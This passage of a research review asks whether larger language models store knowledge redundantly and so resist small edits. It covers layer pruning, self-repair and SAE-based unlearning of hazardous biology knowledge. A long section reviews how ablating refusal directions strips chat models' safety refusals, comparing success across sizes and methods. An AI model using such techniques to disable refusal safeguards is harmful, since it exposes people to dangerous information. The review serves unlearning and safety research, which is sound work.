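The removable layers may not hold spare copies of anything. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store most of the knowledge, while deep layers do more complex computation. In Llama-2-70B, scores on school mathematics problems and on a test of common-sense inference fell as soon as they removed any layers. If they are right, the model keeps its knowledge because the deleted layers never stored it. Deleting the shallow layers instead would not show whether those layers store the knowledge,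 because the deep layers would also lose their input.

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, obtained the opposite pattern across tasks. They pruned ten models of 1.3 to 30 billion parameters by deleting weights, narrowing layers or collapsing layers together, and fitted the remaining performance to

L = L₀ P₀ (1 − r)^α,

where L₀ is performance before pruning, r is the share pruned, and P₀ and α are constants for each kind of task. A larger α means a faster decline. It was 2.42 for question answering but only 0.22 for reasoning. With their fitted constants, a model pruned by half would keep about 82% of its reasoning score and 27% of its question-answering score.

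Part of this difference comes from the scoring. The five reasoning tests are multiple-choice, and guessing scores about 35% on average, so a ruined model still seems to retain much of its ability. The question-answering test, CoQA, requires free-form answers, so guessing does not raise scores in the same way. CoQA also asks about a passage the model has just read, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that pruning removed stored facts. The disagreement with Gromov and colleagues is therefore weaker than it looks, and neither experiment isolates factual recall well.

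Both studies found that larger models often tolerate more pruning. In Sengupta and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-13B and OPT-30B stayed competitive up to 30–40% pruning, while LLaMA-3.2-3B declined sharply before 20%. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025) also found robustness in another large model, LLaMA3-70B, which kept 95.34% of its average performance after losing 20% of its parameters and 91.24% after losing 30%.

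One comparison suggests that the deleted parts were useful, even though such percentages can make them sound worthless. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama2-7B, pruned to various sizes, performed about as well as models trained from scratch at those sizes. The deleted layers thus contributed about as much to performance as the parameters that a smaller model lacks.

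### Whether layers become more alike

Measurements of similarity between layers avoid the damage that deletion causes. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compared the residual stream after different layers on 10,000 passages of text. They reduced the comparison to one number,

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)),

where L is the number of layers, ρ(k) is the average similarity between streams k layers apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. If the streams at different layers were unrelated, D would equal L, and if they were identical it would equal 1.

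Each layer adds to the stream, so the streams resemble one another even when the layers' additions do not. If the additions are completely unrelated, D equals 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. Gahtan and colleagues therefore measure how far a model's D falls below this value. In fifteen of sixteen models, D was 20–44% below it. The gap was 40–41% for OLMo-2 models of 1 to 13 billion parameters and 23–28% for Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion, with no clear trend by size within a family. This counts against the idea that layers become more alike as models grow, although Gahtan and colleagues caution that D does not show how many layers a model uses.

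*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) examined Qwen-2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models had more layers doing substantial work, but the share of such layers stayed about the same, so the number of layers not doing substantial work grew too. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that a deeper model mostly spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

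Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, report that most middle layers in Pythia models turn the residual stream by a small angle, and that the average angle shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. They argue that these layers act like an ensemble of similar estimators whose errors partly cancel, so adding layers improves the average without adding a new stage of reasoning. This would be redundancy across layers that grows with depth.

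Removing what such layers share may take more than one direction. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of their gap to similarity between the layers' additions, using a measure that ignores rotation. Liu and colleagues found that neighbouring additions to the same token's vector usually point in quite different directions. Both results could hold if different layers write similar information along different directions. In that case, removing a direction found at one layer would not remove the information at the others, and a developer would have to find a new direction for each layer. This is a conjecture, because neither experiment followed a particular fact.

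### How far later layers repair an ablation

Self-repair is the most direct sign that a model has another source for something it has lost. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. For each of 1,209 prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced one layer's attention output with its output on an unrelated prompt. They then measured the logit of the model's preferred answer, its score before conversion to a probability.

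A component's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's leading answer. Ablating the component would lower the logit by that amount if nothing else changed, but in practice the logit fell by much less. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower this logit, also lowered it less. For ablated layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost direct effect. The developers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training, so dropout cannot explain the repair.

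In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) used ordinary text to test the effect of ablating single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, and the largest had 7 billion parameters. Rushing and Nanda calculated self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

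Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in every model family they tested after removing an attention head, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model predicted the correct token better without the head. Part of the repair came from rescaling rather than from other components taking over. A model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its output, and removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. On the tokens where a head mattered most, the rescaling offset very roughly 30% of the head's direct effect. They report self-repair across model sizes, but no trend with size, and McGrath and colleagues studied only one model.

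### Repair as the release of a brake

A later experiment casts doubt on whether much of this repair reflects spare copies. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short factual statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons, the core, that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the core's signal by a dose λ rather than simply deleting it. At λ = 1 the core is untouched, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it carries the signal of the opposite answer.

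They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. For 68 of them, the contribution E fitted a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the contribution at λ = 0 and γ is a fixed slope. A component that switched on only after damage would give a bend, not a line. The lines, fitted at three doses, also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses that Ahmad and colleagues had held back. For 52 of the 68 components the slope was negative. These components, which they call counterweights, pull against the core even in the unedited model, and they pull less as its signal weakens.

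Rushing and Nanda give an example for MLPs in which one component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The model appears to have repaired 70% of the damage, even though no second component holds the information. A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence of a spare copy, and the 70% that McGrath and colleagues measured is better read as an upper limit on what spare copies supplied. In layer 23 of their 32-layer model, almost the whole response came from MLPs subtracting less.

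Language models may still have backups. Rushing and Nanda found that some attention heads in GPT-2 Small copy a name from earlier in a sentence, and that later heads take over when those are ablated. Feeding the later heads the residual stream that the earlier heads normally read made them copy names too, so they can do it themselves. Ahmad and colleagues retested heads from this circuit, and seven of the ten they could reach acted as counterweights. A head can work against the others in the unedited model and still be a capable substitute after they are ablated. However, copying a name is a general skill, and neither experiment shows a second store of a particular fact.

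Ahmad and colleagues' own figures also suggest that small edits miss some of what determines the verdict. Even when they gave the core the signal of the opposite answer, 43–47% of the original margin in favour of the correct verdict remained. Other parts of the model therefore affect the verdict, though some of this remainder comes from counterweights opposing the reversed signal. The experiment covers one task at one token position, and the researchers chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. Since all four models are similar in size, the experiment cannot show whether redundancy grows with model size.

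### Signs that larger models are easier to edit

Some evidence suggests that small changes become more effective as models grow. In 2020 Aghajanyan and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted fine-tuning to

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ holds the pretrained weights, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short vector of trainable numbers. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest length of z that gives 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. About 200 numbers were enough to teach RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to recognise paraphrases. Larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

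A random set of 200 directions is unlikely to contain a good solution unless there are many good solutions, and having many is a form of redundancy in the weights. This redundancy means that many different small changes can produce the same new behaviour, not that the model stores more copies of each fact. It makes larger models easier for a developer to alter and potentially easier for an attacker to alter back.

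Concepts may also become easier to locate as models grow. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, concluded that language models represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements linearly once they are large enough. If larger models bring scattered encodings of a concept together along a shared direction, an edit of fixed rank would remove more of that concept, contrary to the argument from redundancy. However, this evidence concerns one broad concept, and counts of refusal directions at different model sizes concern a behaviour, so neither covers a body of facts.

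### Width, depth and training data

Models can grow in different ways, and these affect redundancy differently. The most controlled evidence is for width as a cause, because Nanda and colleagues compared versions of one network that differed in the width of a single layer. But widening one layer is not always enough. When Doimo and colleagues widened only the final layer of a network too narrow to fit its training data, its errors on new images did not fall, and they found that clones depended on spare capacity throughout the network.

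Liu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of depth statistically. They fitted a formula for the loss, with separate terms for width, depth and the amount of data, to about 200 training results from the Chinchilla models. The depth term fell roughly as 1/ℓ^1.2, where ℓ is the number of layers, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent. This is consistent with averaging over similar layers, but other mechanisms can produce a similar curve, so they relied on small artificial networks to choose between explanations.

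Training data may offset both. Gromov and colleagues suggest that smaller models may tolerate less pruning because they were trained on more text per parameter, which leaves less capacity unused. The rapid decline of LLaMA-3.2-3B fits this suggestion, and Sengupta and colleagues conclude that newer, highly optimised small models have less spare capacity. If so, a larger model trained on proportionally more text might be no more redundant than its predecessor. However, the effect of training on the similarity between layers varied. In Gahtan and colleagues' measurements, the gap for Pythia-1.4B shrank from 44% after 2 billion tokens to 26% after 300 billion, while the gap for OLMo-2 models stayed at about 40% from the earliest checkpoints through 5 trillion tokens.

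Nanda and colleagues found more redundancy in vision models pretrained on a larger image collection and in models trained to resist deliberately misleading images. Dropout and another method meant to stop neurons from depending on one another made almost no difference.

### How well the premise holds for each form of redundancy

The best evidence that redundancy grows with model size concerns duplicate neurons within a layer. That evidence comes from vision models, and the finding that the number of duplicates grows in proportion to network size comes from small networks trained on easy datasets. Duplicate neurons are also the form of redundancy that poses the least threat to a low-rank edit.

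The evidence for redundancy across layers is moderate and comes from language models. Researchers can remove more layers from larger models without much loss in performance, mainly because those models have more layers in total. The proportion of removable layers changes little within a model family, and nobody has shown that these layers contain copies of the same facts. Self-repair is evidence that later components sometimes compensate for removed ones, but not that they do so more in larger models.

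None of these experiments compares contexts at several model sizes, so it is essentially untested whether larger models are more likely to encode the same knowledge along different directions in different contexts. This is the form of redundancy most likely to make a small edit fail. The little evidence on truthfulness suggests that larger models share directions across contexts more than smaller ones do.

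Deletion and similarity measurements also don't show whether a model can infer a missing fact from others it retains. That ability probably does grow with size, since larger models contain more knowledge and reason better.

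## Experiments that ablate the refusal direction in models of different sizes

Researchers have tested single-direction ablation on refusal more than on any other behaviour, and in model families that span a wide range of sizes. These experiments are therefore the closest available test of whether a rank-one edit works less well as models grow. A successful edit removes a safeguard and leaves the model's knowledge intact, which is the reverse of what a developer wants, but the geometrical question is still how many directions an edit must remove before the behaviour stops.

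### One direction in 13 chat models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Ablating it made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Other capabilities changed little. The direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and on harmless requests, the same kind of mean difference that LEACE removes.

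If larger models represented refusal in more separate directions, ablating one direction should work less well in them. Arditi and colleagues ablated a single direction in Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the success rate did not fall steadily with size.

### Cones of refusal directions

Other directions may control refusal too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them by optimisation and found whole regions, which they call concept cones. A cone of dimension N contains every direction of the form

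λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

where the b's are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Ablating any direction in a refusal cone should suppress refusal, and adding it should induce refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

Wollschläger and colleagues also compared Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, directions sampled from a cone failed more often as the cone's dimension rose, but the increase was slower in the larger models. They suggest that the larger models' wider activation vectors may leave more room for distinct directions that work. The vector has 5,120 coordinates in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

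The redundancy argument needs directions that an edit must remove together, but ablating any one direction in a cone suppresses refusal, so a cone does not by itself support the argument. As a toy example, suppose a harmful request adds 1 to the residual stream along each of two directions at right angles, and the model refuses if the total exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, ablating either direction leaves a total of 1, so the model answers. Ablating any mixture of the two with non-negative weights works at least as well, so the model has a two-dimensional refusal cone even though a rank-one edit is enough. With a threshold of 0.5, ablating either one alone is no longer enough, but ablating the direction halfway between them still works because it leaves a total of zero.

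A larger cone can therefore mean that an editor has more single directions to choose from, each of which removes refusal. The example also shows that fewer single directions can work when a model refuses more firmly, even if it represents refusal in the same way.

### Why orthogonal directions need not be independent

Two directions at right angles may look like two separate mechanisms. At the layer where the edit takes place, they do not interfere. If r and v are orthogonal unit vectors, ablating v leaves the activation's extent along r unchanged:

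r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x.

But the next layers compute nonlinear functions of the whole vector x, including the part along v, so removing that part can change what they write along r. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect. They found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means, and ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

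cos(x(l), λ) = cos(x_μ(l), λ) and cos(x(l), μ) = cos(x_λ(l), μ),

where x(l) is the normal activation, and x_μ(l) and x_λ(l) are the activations when μ or λ is ablated throughout the network. In words, removing one direction must not change how closely the activations align with the other, even after all the intervening computation.

Several refusal directions came close to meeting this criterion, although each additional one was less effective alone. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together raised the success rate, but it took four to outperform the single difference-in-means direction. This is better evidence of separate mechanisms than the cones are, because the effects add up. The combined ablation experiment covers only this small model, so it cannot show whether larger models have more independent mechanisms.

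### The Qwen3 size series

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports the clearest decline in success rate with model size. Winninger edited four Qwen3 models and one older Qwen 2.5 model. The success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the model both agreed to help and gave harmful information. Winninger compared the difference in means with methods that find several directions. The last column below gives the lowest and highest success rates among those methods when they removed five directions.

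| Model | Unedited | One direction (difference in means) | Five directions (range across methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.79–0.94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.56–0.92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.34–0.73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.12–0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.72–0.96 |

Ablating a single refusal direction removed most refusals from the smallest Qwen3 model but almost none from the two largest. Based on these results, Winninger suggests that larger models encode complex behaviours in higher-dimensional subspaces.

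Most of the decline happened between 4B and 8B, so it was less gradual than it looks. The smallest model already complied with a fifth of the requests before any edit, so the edit raised its success rate by 0.60, compared with 0.49 at 4B. Ablating random directions also raised the smallest model's success rate, from 0.22 to 0.45, so part of its apparent sensitivity had nothing to do with refusal. Ablating random directions did not reduce refusal in the larger models.

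The Qwen 2.5 result makes size an unlikely explanation for that step. Ablating one direction in the 7B model gave a success rate of 0.65, compared with 0.07 in the slightly larger Qwen3 model. The two generations differ in their training, and Qwen3 models reason at length before answering. Winninger computed the directions from activations at the end of the request, before that reasoning starts. If the reasoning determines whether a model refuses, these directions could miss part of the mechanism.

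Ablating even five directions reached only 0.19 at 14B. Refusal may occupy more than five directions in that model, or the methods may have chosen the wrong ones. The choice made a large difference at 8B, where ablating five directions gave anything from 0.34 to 0.73 depending on the method. After the edits, the 14B model also did worse on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, which Winninger could not explain. The edits probably removed something other than refusal, since they harmed general ability but barely affected refusal.

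The additional directions also did not all behave like refusal directions. When Winninger added them to Qwen3 8B's activations on harmless requests, the second caused some refusals but soon made the output nonsensical. The third and fourth had no clear effect, and the fifth caused no refusals. Ablating them along with the first did help, but they are unlikely to be spare copies of it. Backups may still exist, since Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found refusal features in a 2B and an 8B model that stay dormant until an edit suppresses earlier ones, a form of self-repair.

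The grading is another weakness. Winninger used two language models as judges, which agreed 84% of the time, and says the method is not rigorous enough. Some answers are hard to grade even by hand, such as bomb instructions whose main ingredient is soap. Errors of this size could easily change the 0.51 at 4B, but they probably don't explain a fall from 0.80 to 0.06.

### Other comparisons between sizes

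Differences in how firmly models refuse before the edit can distort a comparison between sizes. *Willing but Unable* (2026) reports how often unedited models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters refused to write code with a security flaw. The rates were 0%, 73% and 100% on one set of prompts, and about 7%, 5% and 100% on another. If larger models refuse more firmly, the toy example's lower threshold applies to them, and ablating an imprecisely chosen direction may fail to stop refusals even though ablating a better one would still be enough on its own. A 100% refusal rate also doesn't show how far above the threshold a model is. A fair comparison would need models of different sizes that refuse equally firmly before the edit.

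Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, measured the effect of adding or subtracting a refusal direction instead of ablating it. They used multiple-choice questions in which one option was a refusal, and chat models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The effect became smaller as the models grew. They fitted it to

y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x),

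where y is the largest effect at any layer and x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models, so almost all of the decline comes between the two smaller ones. A curve with three constants can pass through three points whatever the true relationship is. Ali and colleagues suspect that the additional computation in larger models drowns out the added vector. That would make a push of a given strength less effective without any increase in the number of refusal directions.

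Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked at single attention heads in models that refuse harmful or politically sensitive requests. Frank weakened the direction that marks a request as sensitive in one head's output at a time. The effect was how much more probable this made the answer to a matched harmless request, in nats per token, a logarithmic unit. For the head with the largest effect, it was smaller in the larger model of all four pairs:

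| Smaller and larger model | Largest effect of one head |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 and 0.129 |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 1.422 and 0.083 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 and 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 and 0.016 |

The declines range from 1.3-fold to 57-fold. Across families, size predicted the effect poorly, with an effect of 0.382 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.015 in Mistral-7B. The trend within families suggests that larger models spread refusal over more heads, which makes edits to single heads less effective. It does not show that the heads use more directions. If they share a direction, one projection can remove everything they write along it, as with duplicate neurons.

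Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer models and found that resistance to removing refusal varied with model family, method and budget, and did not rise uniformly from one generation to the next. The paper also cites a study of 24 open models in which susceptibility to this removal did not depend on size.

### Distinct directions that act as one control

The number of refusal directions researchers find also depends on what they count as refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of harmless requests that only sound dangerous. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost orthogonal. Yet adding any of them had nearly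 the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of refusal, such as whether the model cited the law or said it was confused.

Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. The evidence for that is weaker than it seems, because at the strengths they report, most of the directions made the models refuse nearly every request, harmful or harmless. Two different mechanisms would look alike if both made a model refuse almost everything.

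On harmful prompts drawn from all the categories, ablating a direction from a single category stopped at most 14% of Gemma's refusals and 39% of Llama-3-8B's. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81% of Gemma's and 70% of Llama's. The refusals therefore share a substantial component, which a rank-one edit can remove if its direction comes from sufficiently varied examples. Joad and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. They found a core of features common to the categories and a long tail of specialised ones. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and leave open whether models above 70 billion have more redundant mechanisms.

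*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines the number of directions more carefully. A behaviour is t-dimensional if control over it improves with more directions up to t and hardly improves beyond that, both when adding directions and when ablating them. By this standard, refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional in a 3B and an 8B model, although several distinct directions worked about equally well.

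Five directions did not, however, reliably control refusal when the models were explicitly instructed to decline every request. In the 8B model, ablating them left the refusals largely in place, and in the 3B model it also made the text incoherent. Ablating the directions for harmful requests had little effect on these instructed refusals. The two kinds of refusal look the same in the output, but an edit that targets one leaves the other mostly intact, much as in the earlier illustration of a concept stored along a different direction in each context.

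*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly reports that activations for mistaken refusals of harmless requests needed substantially more components to account for 80% of their variance than activations for refusals of harmful ones. But variance measures how diverse the activations are, and stopping the behaviour may not require removing all that diversity.

Training data may partly determine this geometry. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, linked the concentrated refusal subspace of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to the repetitive openings of its training refusals. Fine-tuning on refusals with more varied openings could spread the changes in the activations over more directions and make ablation less effective. If developers train their larger or newer models on more varied refusals, those models could resist rank-one edits for a reason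 unrelated to size. That might help explain the gap between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3, although nobody has tested this.

### Why refusal is only a partial guide to stored knowledge

Editing refusal changes whether a model gives an answer but leaves the stored facts behind the answer in place, which is why the edited models could supply harmful information. The edited model can also still recognise a sensitive topic, because recognition is separate from the model's policy on how to respond. Frank reports that linear probes identified politically sensitive prompts with 94–99% accuracy in four models, although the models' responses ranged from propaganda to accurate answers.

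Refusal is also a much simpler target than a body of facts, since a model either refuses or complies. Chat models learn much of their refusal behaviour late in training, from examples that often begin alike, but they learn facts from many documents that express them in different ways. So the success of a rank-one edit on refusal is weak evidence that a similar edit could remove knowledge of virology.

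It is also hard to draw conclusions about knowledge removal from failed attempts to ablate refusal. The edit may fail on a larger Qwen3 model because its developers trained it to refuse more firmly or because it reasons before answering, and neither would give it more copies of a fact. The standard of success also differs. An edit that stops 90% of refusals has largely defeated the safeguard, but one that removes 90% of a set of hazardous facts may leave enough to cause harm or to let an attacker recover the rest.

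Ablation worked with one direction drawn from many kinds of refusal but failed with most directions drawn from a single kind. This is the finding most relevant to knowledge removal. The same approach could help a developer erase a subject, but only if the model's representations of that subject share a component, as its refusals do.

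## Experiments that erase a concept or topic with a small edit

A developer who wants to remove dangerous biology knowledge has to edit content rather than a behaviour such as refusal. Researchers have tried small edits on several kinds of content, including grammatical categories and topics such as golf or computer hacking. Only the experiment on grammar covers a wide range of model sizes.

### Erasing part of speech from every layer

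In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased each token's part of speech from the input to every layer of four Pythia and three LLaMA models. They used an automatic tagger to label about 4 million tokens of text similar to each family's training data, fitted an eraser to each layer in turn, and measured the loss on another 4 million tokens. If the tag set was similar to the 18 tags they used for BERT, each eraser removed at most 17 directions per layer.

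Almost any edit does some damage, so they also erased random subspaces of the same rank as a control, drawing new ones for each batch of text. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is the loss from predicting tokens by their overall frequency alone.

| Model | Unedited | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
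| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |

Erasing part of speech more than doubled the loss in every model, while erasing random directions barely raised it except in the smallest model. All seven models therefore rely heavily on part-of-speech information that a linear classifier can extract. The size of the effect probably depends on editing every layer. When Belrose and colleagues edited BERT one layer at a time, edits before layer 8 changed its predictions only mildly, perhaps because later layers recomputed the information.

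If larger models had more ways to represent part of speech that a linear edit misses, the edit should damage them less. The damage instead grew with size in LLaMA, from 1.04 bits at 7B to 1.34 at 30B, and showed no steady trend in Pythia. This is only weak evidence against the redundancy argument, because larger models have more layers and so undergo more edits. The LLaMA trend also disappeared with SAL, an earlier linear eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates, where the losses were 3.24, 3.26 and 3.16. Three of the Pythia models did worse than the frequency baseline after the edit, which suggests that it damaged them more generally instead of only removing grammatical information.

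The experiment measures how much a model relies on a concept, which is a poor guide to whether an edit could remove a hazardous fact. A model uses part of speech to predict almost every token, but it uses a fact about a particular pathogen so rarely that the average loss would barely change even if an edit removed it. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts.

Harmfulness is one such concept and also seems to be compact. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) examined linear probes for different kinds of harmful content. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the probes' weight vectors, measured by squared singular values. After those directions were removed, retrained probes settled on roughly one new direction, at right angles to the first. This could be a second copy or, as with INLP, what the first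 projection left of the same signal. In either case, these directions indicate that a text is harmful but do not hold the facts in it.

### Suppressing the features of a sparse autoencoder

LEACE needs labelled examples of what it is to erase, and nobody has labelled every idea in virology. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate directions without labels. It is a small network that encodes an activation vector h as a much longer list of feature activations a, and then reconstructs h from them:

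a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec.

The function σ sets most entries of a to zero. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total feature activation. Each feature's direction is its column of W_dec, so changing n features at a layer shifts the activations along at most n directions.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on WMDP's biology questions with two Gemma models of about 2 billion parameters. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. This left 172 of the 1,273 questions for the older model.

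Their case study used a question about antibiotic resistance in bats and a feature that responds to text about natural selection. When they set the feature to zero, which is ordinary ablation, the model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.99. The answer changed only when they clamped the feature to about −20, far below its normal range of 0 to 11. The model then assigned a probability above 0.99 to one wrong option.

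Ablation may have failed because the model stores the fact redundantly, or because the ablated feature never encoded the answer. Clamping the feature to a negative value doesn't seem to have removed the fact either. If it had, the model would likely have spread its probability across the options, but it put high probability on a different answer.

In the newer model, clamping 10 to 20 features at one layer removed a significant part of the measured knowledge. Clamping 10 features damaged the model's predictions on web text less than clamping 20 or 50. However, the clamps harmed the model's answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) did. RMU is a fine-tuning method that pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random direction.

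Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the features' own directions mattered. They detected each feature as before but clamped a randomly chosen feature instead. This worked as well as the original edit in the older model but much less well in the newer one. The edit to the older model may therefore have acted as a biology detector that disrupted whatever the model was computing. Clamping also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the clamp. A plain projection is safer in this respect because a developer can build it into the weights, as Gaintseva and colleagues show.

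Later work was more encouraging. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, clamped features only under certain conditions. They reported that the newer Gemma model got worse at hazardous questions but kept its performance on harmless ones. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, made the change permanent. They selected features that were much more active on hazardous text than on related benign text, then trained low-rank adapters (small matrices added to the weights) to suppress those features in several layers.

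The table shows accuracy on WMDP questions that they had not used for tuning. Guessing scores 25%.

| Model and subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, biology | 55.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 68.3% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, cybersecurity | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | 41.0% | 29.4% |

Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 2.3 points. The larger model ended nearly as close to guessing as the smaller one, so there is no evidence here that the edit works less well at 8 billion parameters. But the two models also differ in family and autoencoder. Ashuach and colleagues caution that some of the information may survive elsewhere in the network, and they leave resistance to adversarial extraction for future work.

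What a feature represents is also hard to determine. CRISP suppressed one Gemma feature whose automatic label was about flowers, although the feature also responded to text on viral replication. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a feature that was selected for cybersecurity but may instead encode the assertive way explanations of WMDP answers begin. Suppressing such a feature could lower the benchmark score without removing any knowledge of hacking.

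### Editing a concept in the weights

PISCES, a method from Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, applies the autoencoder directly to the weights. An MLP's output is a sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … ,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is the fixed vector of weights that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Since the output is a mixture of these vectors, an autoencoder trained on MLP outputs can also break each vᵢ into features.

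The researchers first look for features whose directions raise or lower the probability of words tied to the concept, such as "Hogwarts" for Harry Potter, and check them by hand. They then find the neurons whose weight vectors contain those features most strongly. They set the features to negative values in each of these vectors and replace the original vector with one reconstructed from the edited features. In principle the change lies along only a few directions, but the reconstruction adds small errors in others.

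They erased eleven concepts, including golf, ancient Rome, guns and uranium, and asked open-ended questions about each. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the unedited model's score.

| Measure | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the erased concept | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Questions about similar topics | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| MMLU | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Questions about the erased concept after relearning | 51.5% | 65.4% |

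The last row gives the scores after fine-tuning the edited models on text about the concept, with the answers filtered out. Much of the knowledge returned, so the edit had hidden that part without removing it. PISCES still did better than the alternatives in Llama, where scores for four other methods returned to between 93% and 103% of the original. In Gemma, the score for MEMIT, which edits individual facts, recovered about as little as the score for PISCES (52.1%), but MEMIT had cut the score on similar topics to 38%.

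The larger model forgot more at first and then recovered more. This would be expected if larger models store more copies of a concept, but two models from different families cannot establish a trend, and the larger model may have recovered more because it learns faster.

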